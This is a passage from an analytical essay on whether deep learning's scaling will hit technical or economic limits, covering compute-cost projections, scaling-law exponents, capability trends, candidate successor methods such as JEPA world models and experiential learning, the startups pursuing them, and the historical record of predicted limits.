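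Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums and concluded that progress would need much more efficient methods. In 2021 they noted in IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that if recent gains continued, the error would fall to 5 per cent by 2025. The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* names CoCa as the best image classifier, with an error still at about 9 per cent.

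However, the ImageNet target was poorly chosen. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong, so a model that classified every image correctly would probably miss the target. The translation target had a similar defect. It required a very close match to one reference translation, but a good human translator would often choose different words. Reaching it was projected to cost 10¹⁵ dollars, yet machine translation became cheap and useful without reaching it.

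A commenter on *Preprint*, an Alignment Forum post about the paper, complained that the paper had at first ignored earlier research on scaling and taken a very different approach. A comparison of published models, unlike a scaling-law study, mixes the effect of compute with the effects of other differences between the models.

### Lohn and Musser's projection

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11-fold a year. They priced compute at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations) and calculated when a single training run would cost as much as some famous projects.

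| Expense | Cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper hardware hardly changed the last date. It moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. The supply of chips would run out sooner. By the end of 2025, one training run would need every AI processor in every data centre for three years. Even if Lohn and Musser had underestimated the number of processors tenfold, the supply would last only a year longer.

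They expected the trend to break within two or three years and thought it might already have broken, which it had. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* puts the doubling time of training compute in the deep learning era at six months, or fourfold growth a year. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 240,000 petaFLOPS-days, whereas the old trend implied about 20 million.

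Lohn and Musser were less accurate in predicting that progress would come to depend much more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. Algorithms did become more efficient, but developers also kept enlarging their general models. Lohn and Musser called traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could spread training over many more processors. The largest model described in detail in the report ran on 4,480 processors, whereas the company xAI put 100,000 into a single cluster in 2024.

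Slower growth in compute only delays the budget problem. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion and compute per dollar doubles every two years. On the old trend, spending grows about 8.2-fold a year and reaches $1 trillion after 3.3 years. If compute doubles every six months instead, spending grows 2.8-fold a year and reaches $1 trillion after 6.6 years. This kind of limit has a fairly definite date, but it depends on what investors will pay, whereas a propeller loses efficiency near the speed of sound regardless of budget.

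### Power and chips to 2030

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, projected that within expected limits on cost and hardware, private companies alone could fund training runs with about 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. With better algorithms, these runs would be equivalent to using about a million times GPT-4's compute.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated each physical limit separately. In its central estimates for 2030, electric power would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and chip production would allow 9 × 10²⁹, about 45,000 times. A run at the power limit would need around 6 gigawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Developers would therefore need a site about six times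 as large, or several sites working together.

Funding for such a site is more uncertain. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, which is critical of the spending, cites a JP Morgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data centres from 2026 to 2030 for $5 trillion to $7 trillion. At that price, 6 gigawatts would cost roughly $250 billion to $340 billion. A single training run would cost less, because the owner could also use the site for other models and for serving customers. Still, Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend even $13 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, on a single model.

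### What a small exponent costs

To predict how much their models will improve, developers need to know how error falls with compute as well as how much compute they can afford. If error is proportional to *C*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is compute, dividing the error by *k* takes *k*^(1/*a*) times as much compute. The table shows how strongly this multiple depends on *a*.

| Exponent *a* | Where it applies | Compute to halve the error | Compute to cut it tenfold |
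|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Estimates from random samples | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.15 | Removable error of language models | 100 times | 4.6 million times |
| 0.11 | ImageNet (Thompson and colleagues) | 512 times | 1 billion times |
| 0.05 | Total error of language models, OpenAI's 2020 fit | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Small improvements become expensive too. At an exponent of 0.05, each successive 10 per cent reduction in error multiplies the compute required by 8.2. If the first model cost $1 million, the next three would cost about $8 million, $68 million and $560 million, and together would remove 27 per cent of the original error.

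### Coveney and Succi's wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) conclude from exponents like these that language models cannot reach the reliability science requires. Scientists who run simulations by random sampling already struggle with an exponent of 0.5. Even at 0.1, which Coveney and Succi consider generous for language models, cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times the resources.

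Coveney and Succi also propose a reason for the small exponents. If a network only multiplied and added its inputs, a bell curve of inputs would give a bell curve of outputs, and the network would learn very little. Real networks are nonlinear, which lets them learn but can also produce many more extreme values. Such values are hard to estimate from samples. In one of their examples, with extremes up to 100 times the typical size, an estimate needs 10,000 times as many samples to be as accurate as it would be for a bell curve. They link this difficulty with rare, extreme values to model collapse. Large data sets also contain many correlations that arise by chance.

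This mechanism is plausible, but Coveney and Succi do not derive the value of any exponent from it. They acknowledge that the outputs can stop following a bell curve without having extreme values. They use "wall" in the strict sense to mean a point where more resources make results worse, and they report that language models have not reached one.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as error. The exponent of 0.05 describes total prediction error, including the part that no model can remove. Without that part, the exponent is nearer 0.15. Cutting the remaining error tenfold then takes millions of times the compute instead of 10²⁰ times, which is still far too much to buy. Prediction error also differs from the rate of wrong answers. Coveney and Succi concede that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, and that a model can correct a mistake partway through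 its reasoning.

Uncorrected mistakes accumulate. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of steps, it completes 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. A reliable check prevents much of this, because a mistake caught early does not spoil later steps. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model with its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Coveney and Succi themselves suggest letting a language model propose steps while other components evaluate them. Their pessimism is therefore most convincing for work without a reliable check.

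### Theorems about unavoidable errors

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that some errors will remain however large models become. Their first theorem uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. They list all the models in some class and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to differ from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

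A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors for each model. Its printed proof mistakenly assigns question *k* to a model by taking the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model gets only one question. The result is still correct, since one could choose a sequence in which every model appears infinitely often.

Both theorems define the correct answers so that they contradict a list of existing models. They do not show that these models fail on any question people care about. The correct answers are also computable, so some program outside the list gets all of them right.

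The third theorem concerns a real problem, whether a given computer program will eventually stop. If a model answered this wrongly in only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that was always right. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists, so the model must be wrong infinitely often. The same limit applies to the ordinary tools that programmers use to check code, which are useful partly because they can return "unknown", whereas the theorem requires a yes or no every time.

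Mohsin and colleagues also show that the number of examples needed to learn facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. This result is more relevant to practice, because a model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen. It could look the date up, though they argue that retrieval has its own failures.

These theorems rule out a model that is right about everything. They do not give the error rate on useful questions or the size at which a model stops improving. No propeller can be perfectly efficient either, but engineers built propellers that were 90 per cent efficient.

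### Deriving a scaling law from language

Deep learning's closest counterpart to the aerodynamics of propellers is the theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which predicts how quickly error falls as the amount of text grows.

The theory starts from the fact that a model can learn from a distant word only if that word's connection to the next one stands out from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls roughly as *n*^(−β). Chance fluctuations in a text of *P* tokens fall as *P*^(−1/2). The two are equal at a distance of

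n* = P^(1/(2β)),

and the model cannot make use of words further back until it has more text. The uncertainty about the next token also falls as the model takes more of the preceding words into account. It approaches its minimum as *n*^(−γ). Substituting *n** for *n* gives

removable error ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, 100 times as much text would let the model use ten times as many preceding words, which would halve the removable error. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They then trained small models on each collection, and the errors fell at about the rates predicted by the theory, which has no adjustable constants.

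This comes much closer to independent theory than a curve fitted to past models does, but it still depends partly on trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues counted correlations directly in the text and used trained language models to estimate γ, which they could not measure directly. Three types of network gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use nearby words. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, so a different design could in principle change the result. Nobody has tested the formula at the scale of commercial models.

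Even if it holds at that scale, it gives a rate of improvement but no point of failure. Deep learning has no established theory that predicts a sudden loss comparable to the one compressibility causes.

### Which claims about scaling can be wrong

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often combine. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that prediction error falls as a power law when compute grows, so it would be wrong if the error levelled off. The strong hypothesis holds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result can refute the strong hypothesis, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a large model lacks some ability, a supporter can always say that a larger one will have it.

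They consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, because people care about scaling for what models can do. They also warn that some sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score a test. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score can jump while the error on each digit falls smoothly.

Sceptics must also specify what will fail. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. That was a reasonable description of the situation in February 2025, but people disagree about what would count as general intelligence. Later models do not clearly refute the claim, because their developers also relied on reinforcement learning and other methods besides scaling.

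### Capability trends to October 2026

Measured trends in ability are easier to test than either hypothesis. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. This is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measures for the period since September 2024. The index therefore shows no slowdown, but it leaves out what the models cost, and equal gains in points need not be equally useful.

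METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. No time horizon for GPT-6 Astra had appeared by early October, so this measure cannot show whether the trend continued after the spring.

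The earlier figures are still useful for judging Coveney and Succi's argument. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, a model with a horizon 61 times as long must make them 61 times less often. At an exponent of 0.15, this would take almost a trillion times the compute, far more than Epoch AI thinks possible even in 2030. Prediction error is evidently a poor guide to the length of task a model can complete, probably because much of the increase in horizon came from reinforcement learning and better ways of using the models.

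Other evidence is less favourable. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argued from OpenAI's charts that a gain which takes 100 times the compute when a model answers questions takes about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. If so, developers could within a few years use up the gains from reinforcement learning that take little compute.

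### Progress at constant cost

These trends follow the best models, whose developers spend more each year, so they don't show whether a fixed budget buys steadily better models. According to Lohn and Musser, matching the 2012 image classifier AlexNet took a twenty-fifth of the original compute by 2018. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over the same period, so much of the progress came from larger budgets.

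Efficiency has probably improved faster since then. CNAS estimated that better algorithms and hardware together would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 each year, algorithms account for 2.8. A developer with a fixed budget then gains the equivalent of four times the compute each year, while one whose actual compute grows fourfold gains the equivalent of 11 times. If ability rises with the logarithm of this effective compute, progress on a fixed budget would be a little over half as fast as progress at the frontier. It might be even slower because finding better algorithms may itself take more compute, as Thompson and colleagues point out.

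The cost of running a model also matters. Coveney and Succi report that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on scale, as for GPT-4o. They found that it wrote better but did not improve substantially in mathematics or science. Models that reason at length before answering did better in those subjects, but they need more compute to answer. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that on OpenAI's own chart, each equal improvement in the score requires multiplying that compute.

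By June 2026 Marcus had turned to profits, writing in an article quoted by Fortune (2026) that AI companies were fighting price wars while paying for ever larger data centres, and had "low or even negative margins" because they all sold much the same product. Low prices benefit users, but if margins stay low, investors may refuse to fund a fourfold increase in compute every year. Progress would then slow towards the rate possible on a fixed budget.

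## Candidate successors to deep learning and who is building them

Since 2024, several prominent researchers have left the largest AI companies to build something other than a bigger language model, and investors have given them billions of dollars. Their ventures might satisfy the fourth and fifth conditions, a calculated alternative and practitioners who commit to it. It is easy to find practitioners who have committed to an alternative, but hard to find calculations that support one.

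### What would count as a replacement

A new method could replace large language models without replacing deep learning. Deep learning covers any large neural network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A network trained this way on video instead of text would still be deep learning.

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* applies Kuhn's scheme to the field and identifies four paradigms: expert systems, in which people wrote rules for the machine; machine learning; deep learning; and today's general-purpose models. It traces the first two changes to bottlenecks researchers had already encountered. Extracting rules from human experts could take years or decades, and early machine learning required people to choose by hand which features of the data mattered. In Constant's terms these were functional failures, so on this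 account the field has little experience of changing its methods because of a predicted failure.

Researchers disagree about whether a new paradigm is necessary. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists new paradigms as one of four routes to more capable systems, alongside further scaling, large groups of cooperating models, and models that improve themselves. Genewein names continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and inventing new concepts as weaknesses of existing systems. He reports no consensus on whether improving those systems could overcome these weaknesses.

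### World models

A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He told a conference in July 2026 that language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

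LeCun's design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. A network called an encoder, *f*, turns an image or video clip into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, *p*, predicts the representation of a later moment from the current one. Training reduces the error

‖p(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²,

where *x* is the scene now, *a* an action and *y* the scene afterwards. Because the system never has to reproduce *y* itself, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that needs to know where a bouncing ball is going but not what its surface looks like.

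The system can eliminate the prediction error without learning anything if the encoder turns every scene into the same numbers. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, calls this representation collapse and describes the usual remedy, an extra term in the training objective that forces the representations to keep information. One version penalises the encoder when any of its numbers varies too little from scene to scene.

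To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions inside the model, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It can then carry out the first action and plan again from the new scene.

Meta carried out the largest published test. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it the effects of actions. Without further training, the model controlled robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects. Meta reported a success rate of 65 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar objects. When predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, the model included the right action among its five guesses about 40 per cent of the time, more often than earlier specialised models.

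Predicting representations also saves time. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the robot version needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels. Both are world models, so these figures don't show how either compares with language models. Even at the faster speed, planning a ten-action task would take almost 3 minutes, while a person would finish the whole task in seconds.

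Later work has tried to extend the method. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the whole system directly from pixels, and *H-JEPA* (2026) adds planning at several levels, which long tasks would need. However, *From Generation to Simulation* notes that a version that represents uncertainty about the future has been checked only in theory and in toy experiments. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's own circle showed existing models to be brittle.

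LeCun supports his view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text in a large training set. He infers that text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why networks need so much data, Gwern (2024) objects that raw sensory data is extremely repetitive, so counting its bytes means little. People born blind or deaf receive much less of it, and their general intelligence is often normal. V-JEPA 2 was also trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as the child had been awake.

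JEPA would replace language models but not deep learning, since both of its parts are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Its supporters predict that language models will never plan reliably because they lack a model of the world. But language models have steadily become able to complete longer tasks, which is evidence against this prediction, at least for work done on a computer. That evidence is less relevant to robots.

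### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, wants to do without human data altogether. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building what he calls a superlearner. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe it as a system that learns from the consequences of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. They are investors in the company, so they are describing its aims, not assessing them.

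Without a pretrained network to start from, such a system needs some way to tell good actions from bad ones before it has ever succeeded. One common method, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects it after every step:

new V = V + α(r + γV′ − V).

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V′* is the estimate for the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α scales the correction. If *V* is 5, *r* is 1, *V′* is 8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.32. Over many steps, information about a distant reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

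DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in April 2025, faced one of the hardest published tests. It learned a world model of the video game Minecraft and practised inside that model. Without any human examples, it mined a diamond, a long task with many intermediate steps. However, the researchers rewarded it for each of twelve items on the way, so people had still supplied an outline of the solution. In October 2025 a group including Silver and Junhyuk Oh reported a learning rule that a computer had discovered automatically. It outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and also worked well on games not used in its discovery. Oh has since joined Ineffable as one of six additional "cofounders", according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

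All of these tests took place in games, which have the same advantages as Go. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", so the company has to build simulations rich enough that what the agent learns in them is useful outside them.

Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the 2025 essay about experience, has a new company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview about it, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep learning while in use. Language models stop learning when training ends, and Sutton thinks they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

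His proposed design is OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes three special features: every part learns continually, every parameter has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. Separate step sizes would let the agent change some parameters quickly while protecting those that hold settled knowledge.

In 2024 Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured one of the problems that this design addresses by training ordinary networks on a long series of image classification tasks. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline. This is good evidence that the usual training method is badly suited to lifelong learning. It does not establish Sutton's broader claim that catastrophic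 forgetting, in which new learning erases old knowledge, is "totally curable", because losing old knowledge is a different problem from losing the ability to learn.

Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. One Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training, draws up to 700 watts, and its 80 gigabytes of memory would hold 8 per cent of the parameters at one byte each. Sutton and Javed have not shown how to reach the target.

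Silver's programme would replace pretraining on human text but keep deep learning, since the game-playing systems it builds on were deep networks. Sutton goes further in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asking for "fundamentally new ideas". Even so, the method in his 2024 experiments was a modified form of gradient descent.

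### Learning from as little data as people do

The company Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder. A rough count gives a figure near the low end of that range. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Llama 3 trained on about 12 trillion, or 120,000 times as many.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the model also learned far more facts and languages than any child knows. Gwern points out that networks often learn about as efficiently as people or animals when given the same narrow task and similar data. One such experiment compared the vision of newborn chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a network trained on what the chicks had seen.

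Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts the 50 supervised hours Florida requires for a driving licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles per hour, the learner would drive 1,500 miles, about 1/130,000 of Waymo's distance. This comparison overstates how much driving Waymo's system needed, because much of that distance came from carrying passengers. It also leaves out the sixteen years the learner had already spent watching the world.

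Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. It has not published a method that comes near its target. Among existing methods, Kim and colleagues' combination of strong weight decay and ensembling improved results about as much as training on five times as much text would. Reaching a factor of 78,000 would take seven independent gains of that size, and gains from different methods usually overlap.

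In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported training a network with only 7 million parameters to solve the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The network improves its answer over repeated passes. After training on roughly a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them, it solved about 45 per cent of the first set of puzzles and 8 per cent of the harder second set. Much larger language models have since scored far higher, and her network can only solve puzzles. Still, the result shows that a better method can sometimes make up for a model's small size on a problem that seemed to require a huge one.

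Gwern proposes training a very large network for relatively few steps on a small, varied dataset. Each step would correct the network so heavily that it could not memorise its examples. He suggests testing this with models of several trillion parameters, but rates the idea "unlikely".

A data-efficient method that only changed the loss function would leave the deep learning paradigm almost intact, but one that worked without gradient descent would replace the paradigm's central method. Gwern notes that researchers have proposed learning rules based on biology since 1949, and that none has clearly outperformed the standard way of training networks.

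### Program search and neurosymbolic systems

Program synthesis looks for a short computer program that explains a set of examples. A few examples may be enough to identify the program, and it can be correct for every input, whereas a neural network usually gives an approximate answer. The search is hard because there are so many candidates. With 50 possible instructions, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, programs of ten steps. A computer that checks a million a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. If a neural network can narrow each step to five likely instructions, fewer than 10 million programs remain, and the search takes about ten seconds.

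This arithmetic explains why most recent systems of this kind contain a neural network. In 2025, Julien Pourcel and colleagues reported that language models solved 52 per cent of a public set of the easier ARC puzzles by writing and refining programs, then training on their own attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, is probably the largest test of this approach. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the models then revise the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a well-known method from 1969. Google said a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered saves 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

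Neurosymbolic systems combine a network with explicit rules or logic. Lanyon AI (2026), a company founded by mathematicians and physicists in Princeton, uses a language model to write a specification in a formal language. Symbolic methods then expand the specification into code together with a proof that the two match. If the proof fails, the system tries again. The company claims that its code is "provably correct", at a small fraction of the cost of leading language models, but it gives no measurements in its announcement. The proof also covers only the match between code and specification, so it would not catch a mistake in the specification itself.

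These methods address the unreliability that Coveney and Succi consider fatal. In their present form, they would not replace deep learning or language models, because they rely on a language model for ideas. A program search that used no neural network would replace both, but there are probably too many possible programs for such a search to find long ones.

### The new companies

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), was less than three months old when it announced its first funding in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said the company would start with fundamental research and could not release a product within three months, according to Financial Express's *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises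 $1 billion funding*.

Less is public about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. McKay's *Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Raises Another $2B at $32B Valuation* describes a company with no product and no public roadmap. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that the company was exploring new ways to develop and scale language models and had told even its investors little. It may therefore not be building a successor to language models.

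Flapping Airplanes is less closely tied to the big laboratories. One founder is the statistician Asher Spector (Harvard Department of Statistics, *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal*, 2026). Its investor Sequoia Capital promises researchers the independence and long horizons of a doctoral programme, on the grounds that corporate politics favours fashionable ideas (*Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*).

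| Company | Best-known founder | Funding | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg) | Language models lack a model of the world |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Valued at $5 billion (Kahn) | A system should discover knowledge through its own experience |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | $3 billion in total by 2025, valued at $32 billion (McKay) | The supply of new human text is ending |
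| Flapping Airplanes | Asher Spector | $180 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Harvard Department of Statistics) | Current models need far too much data |

LeCun and Sutskever expect the present method to fall short of what they want, so their commitments fit the fifth condition. Silver's reason is closer to the second half of Constant's definition, that a different system will do a much better job. Louis Castricato, another founder in the field, had studied language models for almost eight years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

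The investors' money is weaker evidence. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds. Investors also put large sums into the existing paradigm, and a famous founder seems to attract about a billion dollars whether or not he expects language models to fail. Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded to automate the improvement of AI models, raised $1.2 billion in its first round, according to Head Topics' *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round for AI Research*.

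### A comparison with Power Jets

AMI raised roughly a thousand times as much as Power Jets had planned to raise, even after adjusting for inflation. In March 2026 it employed about a dozen researchers, according to IO+, so it had more than $80 million for each of them. Whittle struggled to pay for a second engine, but these companies can afford several failed attempts. They are still small compared with the leading firms. AMI, Safe Superintelligence and Flapping Airplanes had together raised about $4.2 billion, less than 2 per cent of the likely cost of a 6-gigawatt data centre.

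Whittle depended on other manufacturers for expertise, but the new companies hire experts from the incumbents. AMI's team includes several people from Meta, and Ineffable recruited from Google DeepMind. The new companies also use the same equipment as their rivals. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable rents Nvidia processors from Google. Nvidia has also announced joint engineering work with Ineffable.

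LeCun, Silver and Sutskever are poor examples of Constant's outsiders because all three helped create the paradigm they now criticise. Sutton, who spent much of his career at a university, and the founders of Flapping Airplanes fit better. The incumbents have also reacted differently, since British engine makers ignored Whittle for years, while Nvidia sells processors to both incumbents and challengers and Google earns money by selling computing to Ineffable.

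Investors have also asked for less evidence than Falk's firm did. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion from people who, according to the Financial Times, knew little about its research.

### What the leading laboratories spend on alternatives

None of the leading laboratories publishes a budget for methods that might replace language models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of products. That is roughly the most OpenAI could have spent on alternatives that year, but most of the experiments were probably about improving language models.

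Large firms do support alternatives. Meta funded V-JEPA 2 before LeCun left, and Google DeepMind funded AlphaEvolve. Transformer reports that DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Those models generate images, an approach LeCun rejects. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million round for the world-model company Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). A large firm can buy a share in several possible successors for much less than it spends on the existing method. Departures suggest that some researchers still find this support too limited. PYMNTS's *DeepMind Alumni Draw Investors Beyond Large Language Models* reports that in September 2026 Thore Graepel, who had worked on AlphaGo, had left DeepMind and was seeking tens of millions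 of dollars for a new company.

### The missing calculation

No candidate has a quantitative case comparable to Whittle's. Before he had an engine, Whittle could state the performance he expected, and Bramson could test how much that performance depended on efficient components.

An equivalent for deep learning would compare two scaling laws. Suppose the removable error of language models falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and a rival method starts with twice the error at the same compute. If the rival's exponent is −0.3, it catches up after about 100 times more compute. If its exponent is −0.2, it needs about a million times more. A developer could estimate both exponents from small models and judge whether there would be enough compute to reach the crossover. The estimate might be wrong, as Whittle's estimate of compressor efficiency might have been, but others could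 check it.

None of the four companies in the table appears to have published such a comparison. Transformer finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will soon stop working, and describes the sceptics' position as largely a hunch. The best quantitative argument for any alternative is the efficiency of the human brain, which proves that learning is possible with far less data and power. Birds likewise proved that flight was possible long before anyone could calculate how large a wing an aeroplane needed.

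Part of the difficulty is the lack of a common measure. Thrust can be measured in pounds for both jets and propellers, but JEPA's prediction error is a distance between representations it has learned, so nobody can compare it directly with a language model's error on text. To compare the two kinds of system, researchers would have to test both on the same useful tasks, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, at several sizes and with equal compute. AMI has a billion dollars and could afford to run this experiment.

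## How reliable predictions of technical limits have been

The warning about propellers is famous because jets did replace them on fast aircraft. Warnings that proved wrong attract less attention, so a list of famous cases makes predicted limits look more reliable than they are. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* finds the same bias in research on technological transitions, which has mostly studied successful transitions. Optical lithography, the laminar-flow airliner and the perceptron did not develop as confident predictions had led people to expect.

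### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and project a pattern onto it through a template called a mask. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so a printing machine's most important property is the size of the smallest feature it can print.

From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that this method was near its limit. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces their predictions to the Rayleigh criterion, a formula from optics:

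resolution = k₁ × wavelength / NA.

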